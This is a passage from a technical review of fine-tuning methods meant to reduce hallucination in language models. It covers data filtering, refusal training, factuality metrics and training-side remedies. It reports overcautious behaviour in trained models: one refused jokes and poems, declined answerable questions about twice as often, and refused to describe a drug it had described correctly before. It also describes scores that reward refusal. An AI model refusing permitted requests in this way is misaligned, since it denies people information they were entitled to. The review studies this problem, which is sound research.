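That explanation remains a guess after two further tests. Both supply text for the model to work from (web passages in one, conversations between doctors and patients in the other) and score its answers by their overlap with a reference answer. Pythia's scores rose on both, as they should if it had learned to use the text in its prompt. But they also rose on both with dropped examples and with refusals, and the refusal version did best of all, so the gains may have little to do with the passages.

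The treatment makes the most sense for a model that will look things up before answering, because the training then resembles how people will use it. A mistaken flag does little harm because the response keeps all its facts, though the model gets less practice recalling them unaided.

### Training on the model's own answers

The treatments so far all start from a response the base model didn't write. A developer can instead prompt the base model to write the response, on the theory that it will mostly use facts it learned in pretraining. This also removes the need to audit the original response.

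Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, began by testing the theory on biographies. They had Llama-2 7B write one set from memory and another with access to retrieved documents, then trained a copy of the model on each. Evidence supported 55.4% of the claims in the set written with documents and 39.1% of those in the set written from memory. Yet the copy trained on the more accurate set was slightly less accurate, at 35.7% compared with 37.9%. Both copies stated about 13 correct facts per biography, but the one trained on the more accurate set stated about two more false ones than the other.

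For general instructions, FLAME first uses a fine-tuned model to identify which prompts need a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. Prompts that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human responses. For the rest, the base model is given five human-written demonstrations on similar prompts, which show the expected style but don't supply the facts. It then writes ten new responses, which become the training targets.

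With Llama-2 70B and 3,200 demonstrations from Open Assistant, this raised the FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 49.5. False facts per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred the new model's responses 51.2% of the time, so the model doesn't seem to have become less useful. However, accuracy on a mixed set of 141 factual prompts barely changed (54.4 to 54.2).

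The benefit disappeared when Becker and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3 4B, again using Open Assistant. They tested the trained models on biographies and on WildHalu, a set of prompts about 500 real people, places and things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Training data | Supported claims, WildHalu | Supported claims, biographies | Number of supported claims, biographies |
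|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| Evidence Rewrite, short draft | 79.2% | 37.8% | 2,453 |
| Evidence Rewrite, long draft | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 |

Model size is one possible reason. A 4-billion-parameter model writes more falsehoods than a 70-billion-parameter one, and FLAME trains it to repeat them. For the Velmar Bridge, the base model would give the wrong year 60% of the time, and a developer using FLAME would then replace the right year in the dataset with the wrong one.

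Evidence Rewrite, which Becker's team designed to fix this, checks the model's draft before using it. The base model first writes a response, then writes another about twice as long that adds new facts. GPT-4o mini splits the longer draft into claims, compares each with five Wikipedia passages and discards any claim the passages don't support. It then writes a response from the remaining claims, or a refusal if too few remain. The longer draft compensates for the discarded claims, and without it the finished model states a third fewer correct facts in its biographies.

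Evidence Rewrite is the only treatment in the comparison that removes falsehoods the model has learned. If the base model wrongly states that the Velmar Bridge is the longest in the country, Recall Rewrite would keep the claim, but Evidence Rewrite's Wikipedia check should catch it. Its test of knowledge is weak, because a claim counts as known if the model wrote it once and it was true, so a lucky guess of 1931 would pass. That may be why Evidence Rewrite did worse than Recall Rewrite, although Recall Rewrite's many refusals make the comparison uneven.

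### Checking the draft from inside the model

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) replaced the outside check with a classifier on the model's hidden states. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, split them into claims and kept those the classifier predicted to be true. Another language model merged the remaining claims into a training response. They trained the classifier on a few hundred other subjects, using labels from reference documents, so the method still needs some outside evidence.

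The team also wanted to know whether any improvement came from shorter training responses. For each prompt they therefore kept the same number of claims in every version of the data, and they included one version with claims chosen at random. These are the results for biographies by Mistral 7B:

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
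| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the classifier | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own, cut at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own, filtered by the classifier | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Random cuts account for about half of the rise in accuracy from 29.6% to 76.6%. They taught the model to write much less and decline more often, which made it more accurate without any judgement about which claims were true. Shorter answers are less likely to explain the rest of the rise, since the filtered versions produced answers of similar length. But the trained model provided much less correct information. Multiplying the share of supported claims by the number of claims gives roughly 19 correct claims per answer before training and 8 afterwards, not counting the requests it declined.

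The most surprising result, in the last two rows, is that text filtered by the classifier produced a more accurate model than text checked against Wikipedia, despite containing more errors. Newman's team take this as evidence that training data should match what the model internally treats as true. They also found that claims accepted only by the classifier tended to be shorter and less detailed than those accepted only by the Wikipedia check. This could also explain the result, because a model trained on vaguer claims may write vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Keeping the number of claims equal doesn't control for how detailed each one is.

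The advantage over outside checking also varied, from 7 points for Mistral on biographies and 3 points on plots of books and films to almost nothing for Llama-2 on plots (59.2% compared with 59.1%). On Wikipedia biographies, Llama-2's classifier rejected every claim, so the researchers couldn't run that version. All three models had already learned to follow instructions, so a developer preparing data for a base model would have to check that the method also works on that model.

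### Comparing the treatments

No single study compares all of these treatments, and the results below come from different models and tests, so the treatments can't be ranked by the size of their results. Becker and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, using the same base model and demonstrations for FLAME, Wu's cuts, Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite.

A developer can treat different flagged examples differently. Cutting suits a long response with one or two details the model doesn't know. If the unknown fact is the whole answer, as with the lyrics to "Dear Prudence", cutting leaves nothing, so the developer must drop the example, supply the fact, or teach the model to say that it doesn't know. When the probe's result is borderline, as with a claim the model states correctly in six answers out of ten, the original response may be the best available training target.

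| Treatment | The Velmar Bridge example afterwards | Reported result | If the model knew the year after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the example | Nothing remains | Hallucinations on TruthfulQA fell from 63.8% to 54.3% for Llama-2 7B (Wan and colleagues) | The whole example is lost |
| Cut unknown claims | The river only | Supported claims in biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, partly through refusals (Becker and colleagues) | One useful fact is lost |
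| Answer "I don't know" | A refusal | Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, with 58.7% of questions answered (Gekhman and colleagues) | The model learns to deny what it knows |
| Add a note | The river and 1931, then a warning about the year | The notes listed false claims only 1 to 9 points more often than true ones (Wu and colleagues) | The reader gets a needless warning |
| Supply the facts | The same response, with 1931 in the prompt | Hallucinations on TruthfulQA fell from 63.8% to 59.0% for Llama-2 7B but rose from 85.1% to 86.2% for Pythia (Wan and colleagues) | The model gets less practice at recall |
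| Use the model's own answer | The river and whichever year the model writes | FActScore on biographies rose from 44.7 to 49.5 for Llama-2 70B (Lin and colleagues), with no gain for Qwen3 4B (Becker and colleagues) | The year stays if the model happens to write it |
| Check the model's own answer against evidence | The river, and the year if the model guessed right | Supported claims in biographies rose from 36.0% to 42.3% (Becker and colleagues) | The year stays if the model writes it and Wikipedia confirms it |
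| Filter the model's own answer with a classifier | Whatever the classifier accepts | 76.6% of claims supported, compared with 53.4% after random cuts (Newman and colleagues) | The year stays if the model writes it and the classifier accepts it |

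## Whether filtering makes models more honest or only less talkative

A model trained on filtered data usually gets a higher share of its claims right, but that share can rise without the model becoming more honest. The model may have stopped stating falsehoods, which is the aim. It may also have learned to decline hard questions, or to say so little that it leaves out correct information along with the errors. To tell these outcomes apart, auditors need to count true and false claims separately and check which questions the model declined.

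### How a refusal gets full marks

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the measure behind many of the results so far. They split a biography into atomic claims and check each one against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in response $y$, the response scores

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported}],$$

and the model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered. Refusals are left out. Min and colleagues warn that this measures precision (how much of what the model said was right) and ignores recall (how much of what it should have said it did say). A model can therefore raise its score by answering less often or stating fewer facts.

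Becker and colleagues go further and give every refusal a score of 1. With $n$ prompts and $r$ refusals, their version is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\Big(r + \sum_{\text{answered}} f(y)\Big).$$

In Min's tests, for instance, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3% on the rest. Under Becker's version, its score would be $0.142 + 0.858 \times 0.583$, or 64.2%.

The effect is much larger for Recall Rewrite. The Qwen3 4B model trained on its output declined 252 of 500 biographies and scored 76.4, while the ordinary model, trained on the original Open Assistant responses, scored 34.1. Each refusal scores 1, so refusals contribute 50.4 of the 76.4 points. If refusals scored 0, Recall Rewrite would get 26.0 and the ordinary model 33.3. On WildHalu, the same change would turn Recall Rewrite's lead of 84.1 to 74.4 into a deficit of 73.1 to 74.0. A fair score for a refusal lies somewhere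 between 0 and 1, because declining is better than inventing a biography but worse than writing a correct one. Becker's team say that the higher score reflects a more conservative model, not better answers at equal coverage.

*VERISCORE* (2024) uses a measure that penalises silence. If $S$ of the claims in a set $C$ are supported,

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

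and a response with no supported claims gets 0. $K$ is the number of correct claims that counts as a complete answer. *VERISCORE* sets it to the median number of claims in all the models' responses. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as the number of facts a user wants, since nobody can list everything that an open-ended answer ought to contain.

The choice of $K$ can determine which model scores higher. In cases where both of Becker's models wrote a biography, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0. For single answers with those counts, the ordinary model would score 0.65 and Recall Rewrite 0.72 at $K = 10$, but 0.58 and 0.54 at $K = 20$.

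Counting correct claims also doesn't show whether the missing ones mattered. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by extracting a reference set of facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measuring how many of those facts the answer covers. FActScore checks each claim by itself, so a paragraph that combines facts about different people with the same name can score 100%, according to *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024). Becker's checker likewise accepted statements such as "she has released several albums" about people the model had made up, so some of the "correct" claims below are worth very little.

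### Counting the false claims

Becker and colleagues report the number of supported claims, $S$, and the share of claims that are supported, $p$. The number of false claims follows from these:

$$F = S\Big(\frac1p - 1\Big).$$

The table rounds results to the nearest ten and omits claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute. The "UNIT cuts" row refers to Wu's removal of uncertain claims.

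| Training data | WildHalu: declined | Correct | False | Biographies: declined | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 2 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 2,920 | 6 | 5,066 | 9,830 |
| UNIT cuts | 0 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 3 | 5,043 | 6,140 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,950 | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

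On biographies, Recall Rewrite removed about 78% of the false claims and 49% of the correct ones. On WildHalu, it removed about 53% of the false claims and 24% of the correct ones. Recall Rewrite made the model considerably less talkative, but it did more than that, since leaving out claims at random would remove the same proportion of each.

The UNIT cuts removed about 32% of the false claims in biographies and under 1% of the correct ones. On WildHalu they removed about 24% of the false claims with no loss of correct ones. These results are surprising because CCP separates true claims from false ones poorly and the cut-off is arbitrary.

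Filtering may improve accuracy partly by shortening answers, because errors tend to come late. Min and colleagues found that the later parts of biographies were less accurate for all three systems they tested, probably because the best-known facts come first and early mistakes lead to later ones. If a model learned only to stop sooner, a smaller share of its claims would therefore be false, even if it could not tell which ones were. The UNIT cuts reduced the average biography from about 28 checkable claims to 22. Training on responses cut at random to the same length would show how much of the improvement comes from brevity, but Becker's comparison has no such control. In Newman's experiments on biographies, random cuts accounted for about half of the rise in accuracy, though those answers shrank far more.

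Whether the losses are acceptable depends on how bad a false claim is. Suppose a correct claim is worth 1 to a reader and a false one costs $\lambda$. The total value of a model's answers is then $S - \lambda F$, and filtering pays if

$$\lambda > \frac{\text{correct claims lost}}{\text{false claims avoided}}.$$

This threshold is about 0.36 on biographies and 1.5 on WildHalu when Recall Rewrite is compared with the ordinary model, and about 0.6 and 2.7 when it is compared with the UNIT cuts. So a reader who thinks a false claim does twice as much harm as a correct one does good would prefer Recall Rewrite for biographies and the UNIT cuts for the better-known subjects in WildHalu.

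The result was similar but milder with a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite removed about 54% of the false claims in biographies and 30% of the correct ones, and declined 120 prompts. On WildHalu, it removed about 37% of the false claims and 14% of the correct ones.

### Comparing answers on the same subjects

Recall Rewrite's 20-point gain in the share of supported biographical claims compares different sets of people, since the filtered model declined to write about half of them. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, 49% of the ordinary model's claims were supported, compared with 56% of the filtered model's. About 8 of the 20 points therefore come from better answers, and the other 12 from avoiding people the model knew little about. On the 444 WildHalu subjects that both models described, accuracy rose from about 79% to 84%.

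The same figures make it possible to estimate how many claims disappeared through refusals and how many through changes to the remaining answers.

| Claims removed by Recall Rewrite | False | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, by declining | about 5,100 | about 1,400 |
| Biographies, in the remaining answers | about 1,900 | about 1,100 |
| WildHalu, by declining | about 460 | about 470 |
| WildHalu, in the remaining answers | about 840 | about 1,450 |

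Refusals removed most of the false biographical claims, and most of those refusals were well placed. The ordinary model answered 248 of the 252 prompts that Recall Rewrite declined, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. When asked about the Danish archer Maja Jager, it described a Swedish singer who had won a television talent contest, making one true claim and 21 false ones. It gave a mostly correct answer about only one of the people in the declined prompts, the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

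On WildHalu the refusals were less selective. Of the 55 refusals, 31 were about subjects the ordinary model got mostly wrong, and eight were about subjects it got mostly right (at least 70% of its claims were true). One of the eight was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, about which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct. But most of the correct information lost on WildHalu was missing from answers the model still gave, which left out nearly two correct claims for every false one they avoided.

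Some individual answers also became more accurate. The ordinary model described Monocle3, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, as an implant for Parkinson's disease. The Recall Rewrite model described it correctly, with 15 true claims and no false ones. Both models started from the same base, so presumably the base model already contained the information and training on the original responses made it harder to retrieve.

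In other cases the filtered model still invented things. It wrongly gave the Pokémon Glaceon wings, and made 15 false claims where the ordinary model made four. Overall, it made more false claims than the ordinary model on 78 WildHalu subjects and 22 biographies. Becker and colleagues conclude that the training makes the model guess less often but doesn't make its guesses more reliable.

### Changing only the share of known claims

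The treatments compared so far differ in length, style and number of refusals, as well as in whether the training claims were known. To isolate the effect of knowledge, Becker and colleagues built three datasets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. All the factual claims were known to the model in one dataset, half in another and none in the third. Claims that needed no factual knowledge stayed in all three.

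| Known share of factual claims | WildHalu: declined | Correct | False | Biographies: declined | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 5,418 | 980 | 214 | 2,679 | 2,490 |
| 50% | 45 | 5,806 | 1,570 | 13 | 4,268 | 6,540 |
| 0% | 22 | 4,458 | 1,190 | 4 | 3,680 | 5,730 |

The best evidence that knowledge mismatch itself affects long answers comes from a comparison of three models. The model trained only on known claims got 51.8% of its biographical claims right, compared with 39.5% and 39.1% for the other two. On WildHalu, the figures were 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%.

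The 50% and 0% datasets produced almost the same accuracy, which is odd if each unknown claim adds some harm, as Gekhman's regression suggests. The way the datasets were built may explain this. The researchers kept as many claims from each response as the target ratio allowed. If a response had two unknown claims and five known ones, the 50% version kept two of each and the 0% version kept only the two unknown ones, so both versions contained the same unknown claims. The result also fits Kang's account, in which a few confident answers to unfamiliar questions are enough to teach a model to guess confidently.

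Refusals changed even more than accuracy. All three datasets contained 302 refusal examples, yet the models trained on them declined to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies. Kang's experiments suggest that this is because ignorance no longer predicts a refusal when the other demonstrations also assert things the model doesn't know. So the refusal examples seem to work partly because the other answers are filtered.

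The experiment has some limits. Responses averaged 16.5 claims in the 100% dataset, 13.8 in the 50% dataset and 12.6 in the 0% dataset. Shorter training answers tend to make models more accurate, so this difference probably hides some of the 100% dataset's advantage. But removing every known claim can also leave strange text. For example, a response about the Velmar Bridge would give its opening year without saying which river it crosses, and training on such fragments might itself do harm. The experiment also used only one base model and one source dataset.

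In another test, the researchers varied the strictness of Recall Rewrite's rule and included only 100 refusals in each training set. With the default rule, the model's accuracy on biographies was just below that of the UNIT cuts. It also declined 66 of them and made 2,989 correct claims, compared with 5,043 for the UNIT cuts. Without its full set of refusals, Recall Rewrite's elaborate questioning was no more accurate on biographies than a simple probability score. On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model was slightly more accurate (82.8% compared with 81.2%) but again made far fewer correct claims.

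Loosening the rule generally produced more correct claims and more false ones. The strictest version requires both answers to entail the claim on at least three questions. On biographies, it produced more correct claims than the default, 3,198 in total, and fewer false ones, about 3,220 compared with 3,820. On WildHalu, it made about 130 fewer false claims than the default but also 800 fewer correct ones. A developer can use the threshold to set how cautious the finished model is, but the best setting depends on what people will ask it.

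### Declining the right questions

UnknownBench tests whether a model recognises a question that has no answer, which biography prompts can't do because they always have a correct answer. It contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts. The unanswerable ones rest on false premises (FalseQA), ask about invented concepts (NEC), or are real questions with a word replaced by something that doesn't exist (RefuNQ).

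Refusal precision, $P$, is the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable prompts, and refusal recall, $R$, is the share of unanswerable prompts that the model declines. With equal numbers of both kinds, the share of answerable prompts that it wrongly declines is

$$W = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

| Test | Training data | Precision | Recall | Answerable prompts declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Original | 83.1% | 56.6% | 11.5% |
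| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 22.5% |
| NEC | Original | 79.0% | 43.9% | 11.7% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ | Original | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite declined more unanswerable prompts on every test, but roughly doubled the over-refusals. It had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all three tests. But F1 doesn't count correct answers to answerable prompts, so it favours models that decline often. Overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of prompt, changed by −1.8, +3.8 and +2.6 points.

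Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to tell the prompts apart from general readiness to decline. Its measure is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(R) - \Phi^{-1}(W),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that declines at random scores 0, however often it declines. With Recall Rewrite, $d'$ fell from 1.4 to 1.1 on FalseQA, stayed at 1.0 on NEC and rose from 0.7 to 0.9 on RefuNQ. The average barely moved. This calculation assumes that the model's doubts about both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, which may be wrong, but it suggests that most of the change on UnknownBench comes from a lower threshold for declining.

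The dataset's composition still mattered. In the known-share experiment, the model trained only on known claims got the highest F1 on all three tests. On NEC and RefuNQ, the models trained with unknown claims refused no more unanswerable prompts than the ordinary model, and a larger share of their refusals were mistaken.

The Recall Rewrite model also refused some requests that did not depend on facts. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets. The model began its response with the stock refusal on 30 of the 541 prompts, most of which asked for jokes, poems, riddles or opinions. It passed 13.3% of those 30 prompts, while the ordinary model passed 66.7%. On the 504 prompts where its response contained no refusal phrase, the two models passed at about the same rate (56.3% and 56.5%).

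Becker and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which the rewriter had refused requests for a funny joke and a cat drawn with text characters. These mistakes should be easy to fix, because they come from the rewriting step and don't depend on what the model knows.

General ability otherwise changed little. The average over four benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 68.9, with small gains in coding and on TruthfulQA. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 83.6% to 81.3% with no refusals. The ordinary model solved 102 problems that Recall Rewrite missed, and Recall Rewrite solved 71 that the ordinary model missed. If the two were equally able, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Becker's team attribute the difference to variation between training runs, which is plausible, but they would have to train each model several times to confirm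 it.

### A judge who ignores the truth

In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a revised version of the UNIT paper, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested the cuts on two other base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained the models on LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers in seven fields, including medicine and finance. Each run lasted three epochs and used between 10% and 100% of LFRQA, with or without the general demonstrations in LIMA.

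Removing uncertain claims raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons. The gains ranged from 2 to 21 points for Llama and from 1 to 14 for the larger Qwen model. These gains appeared after fewer epochs than PaLM 2-S needed to reach its early stopping point, which is a reason to doubt that early stopping alone will protect a model trained on long answers. But GPT-4o had also rewritten every response that lost a claim, and its plainer style may account for some of the difference.

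To measure informativeness, the team asked GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA. The score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties, so 50 means the two are equal. Llama's score fell in all 16 comparisons, by 6 to 18 points. When trained on all of LFRQA and no LIMA, for example, its biographies went from 50.2% to 70.5% true, while their informativeness fell from 15.6 to 10.0. The Qwen model's score rose in 11 of 16 comparisons.

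Wu and colleagues interpret Llama's lower scores as a cost in useful detail, but they had told the judge to ignore whether the answers were true. A judge following that instruction would prefer the Swedish singer's invented career to a short, accurate note about a Danish archer. If Llama's biographies had kept every correct claim and lost only false ones, the rise from 50.2% to 70.5% would have made them

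$$1 - \frac{50.2}{70.5} \approx 29\%$$

shorter by number of claims, and the judge could have marked them down even though readers had lost nothing true. In Becker's test of the same cuts on Qwen3 4B, the number of correct claims hardly changed. It's therefore likely that the judge rewarded false detail, though without counts of the true claims in Llama's answers nobody can say how much of the fall this explains. A judge who saw the fact-checker's verdicts and counted only true details would give a more useful measure.

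### Facts the model half knows

Strict filtering can also lose information that the model could have supplied. PaLM 2-S did better when trained only on half-known (MaybeKnown) facts than when trained only on its best-known (HighlyKnown) ones. The table shows these results from Gekhman and colleagues by type of test question, along with results for a natural mixture of all four categories. All three models were trained with early stopping.

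| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from MaybeKnown facts, which the model only partly knew. Training on easy facts didn't improve recall of its best-known facts, which it already got right, and left it about 10 points worse at recalling MaybeKnown ones. About a third of the facts in the natural, unfiltered mixture were unknown to the model. Even so, with early stopping, training on that mixture scored 3 points higher than training on only the safest facts.

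These models had to answer every question, so each correct answer they lost became a wrong one. Excessive filtering therefore made them less accurate as well as less informative. It may also remove correct facts from long answers, where the loss is harder to notice because a model can leave out a half-known fact without stating anything false. That would fit the WildHalu results, in which Recall Rewrite lost many correct details from answers on subjects the model knew fairly well.

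### Who loses the rare facts

A filter removes the most material on rare subjects. In tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 80% on the most commonly mentioned people but only 16% on the rarest. People who ask about minor athletes, local politicians or small companies will therefore get the most refusals and the least detailed answers.

How much readers lose when a model refuses to answer depends on whether they can check what they are told. For the people Recall Rewrite declined to answer about, the ordinary model's answers averaged about 6 true claims and 21 false ones. A student with no other source would be better off with no answer. A local historian with access to an archive might still get a few useful leads from such an answer, so a refusal would be a real loss. A list of uncertain claims at the end, as in UNIT, would suit the historian better if the warnings were more accurate.

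Filtering may be worse for people who ask ordinary questions about specialised subjects. A patient or nurse who asked about Lovenox would have received a refusal instead of a fully correct answer. These people gain little from the filter because the unfiltered model was already reliable on their subject, and they can't tell from the refusal that the model could have answered.

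## Ways to limit the harm without filtering

Developers can also change the training instead of the data, for example by stopping it early. If this worked well enough, audits would be unnecessary. A useful benchmark is a model trained only on facts already in the base model's knowledge, since a perfect filter would leave only those facts. Kaplan and colleagues include this comparison in their experiments on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

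### Staying close to an earlier copy

Self-distillation penalises a model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. Kaplan's team first train the model for one epoch, so that it picks up the question format, and freeze a copy as the "teacher". The model then continues training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\operatorname*{mean}_{j}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_j/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\theta}_j/\tau)\big).$$

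The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. In the second, $z_j$ contains each version's scores for every possible token at position $j$, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to 1931, 1932 and 1933 as the year the Velmar Bridge opened, and the target is 1931. Ordinary training pushes the probability of 1931 towards 100%. With $\lambda = 1$ and, for simplicity, a temperature of 1, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the target and the teacher, at 70%, 17.5% and 12.5%. The model has learned the date, since 1931 is now clearly its first choice, but its probabilities have moved only half as far as ordinary training would push them.

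| Training method | Held-out known facts answered correctly | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | 95.8% | None in the data |

Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at about 93% early in standard training, and self-distillation cut the later loss from about 15 points to 2. It closed roughly 70% of the gap between standard training and the perfect filter in the last row. In the two larger models, it stayed within 2 to 3 points of that filter and prevented about 90% of the loss on half-known facts, which is useful because strict audits tend to discard such facts.

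Restricting the weights directly was much less effective. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, was the best of four such methods. Another, elastic weight consolidation, reached 86.9% with a very strong penalty, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Keeping the most likely answers stable seems to be what matters. In a test with invented place names, applying the penalty to just the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

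These controlled results do depend on some sorting, because the teacher's one epoch of training used only known facts.

### Training only the attention layers

If feed-forward layers store most facts, freezing them should let a model learn how to answer without learning the facts in the answers. This worked in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When only its attention layers were trained, it learned 1% of the new facts and still answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. Training only the feed-forward layers caused about as much forgetting as standard SFT.

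Across all the combinations of layers that Kaplan and colleagues tried, models that learned fewer new facts also forgot fewer old ones. Freezing layers therefore has an effect similar to filtering, but nobody has to identify which examples contain new facts. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, however, they report that freezing the feed-forward layers was not enough, and they had to limit training to a single matrix within each attention layer.

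### The same methods on Alpaca

Both methods also worked on 15,000 raw, unsorted Alpaca examples. The AlpacaEval score in the last column is the share of 200 instructions on which a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response, counting ties as half.

| Training method | Known facts correct after five epochs | Fall from the peak | AlpacaEval after four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
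| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

With 200 instructions, sampling error is about 3.5 points, so the AlpacaEval scores don't show which method follows instructions best. Standard SFT reached the highest accuracy on known facts, 86.9% after three epochs. Both alternatives were most accurate at the end of training, but neither beat that score. However, it is hard to know when to stop standard SFT. A developer who chose the epoch by AlpacaEval score would have stopped one epoch later, when accuracy on known facts had already fallen to 80.3%. The main advantage of the two alternatives may be that the timing matters less.

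### Known facts at the end

KnownPatch, which Dang and colleagues introduced in November 2025, changes the order of the training data. They began with the worst case, in which every training example stated a fact unknown to the model, and added examples of known facts at the end. These made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order.

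With a 20% patch, the model was nearly as accurate on questions about the invented people as one trained entirely on known facts, and slightly more accurate on real questions. Even a 5% patch did substantially better than the shuffled data. The patch also helped when it left out one type of fact, such as birth years, so the benefit doesn't come only from practice on the kind of question that suffered. Dang's team think the patch restores the model's attention to the name in the question.

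A developer who used KnownPatch would need to find only a small set of clearly known examples rather than check every claim, and a mistaken flag would do no harm. But most claims in a real alignment dataset are already known and spread throughout it, and nobody has shown that moving some of them to the end would help.

Replay, the older remedy, mixes facts the model already knows into the new training data. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) combined it with repeated auditing. They first trained Qwen2 7B only on facts that SliCK classed as half-known. Even with no unknown facts in training, 21% of the facts the model had known best fell to a lower category, partly because of chance variation between tests. They then retested all the facts and trained on those that were now half-known. In every epoch, they added a fresh 20% sample of the best-known facts. They report that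 this increased the knowledge gained in fine-tuning by 24%.

Their retest also showed that an audit goes out of date. About 31% of the weakly known facts and 3% of the unknown ones had moved up to half-known or better, although none of them had been in the first round of training. A developer could therefore set flagged examples aside and retest them later instead of deleting them.

Replay can protect only knowledge covered by text the developer can train on again, and the original pre-training text is often unavailable. Replay also did not prevent the initial collapse in the small biography network.

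### Teaching the facts first

Prerequisite learning removes the mismatch by teaching the model the missing facts before SFT begins. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, use two LoRAs. They train the first, $\Delta_{\text{know}}$, on paraphrased statements of every fact that the target responses need. They then freeze it and train the second, $\Delta_{\text{skill}}$, to write the responses:

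$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal{L}\big(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\ \mathcal{D}\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model. During this second step every fact is already available, so the model has no reason to learn to guess. The finished model is $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$, without the first LoRA. The hope is that a model trained to draw on the added facts will now draw on its own.

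The method even works on fiction. For longer responses, Liu's team invented people and medical subjects, and taught several versions of the facts about each one. The right response depended on which version was loaded, so the second LoRA had to learn to consult the stored facts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training method | Biographies: accuracy | Claims per biography | Medical summaries: accuracy | Short questions: accuracy |
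|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| SFT on familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| SFT on the invented data | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prerequisite learning | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

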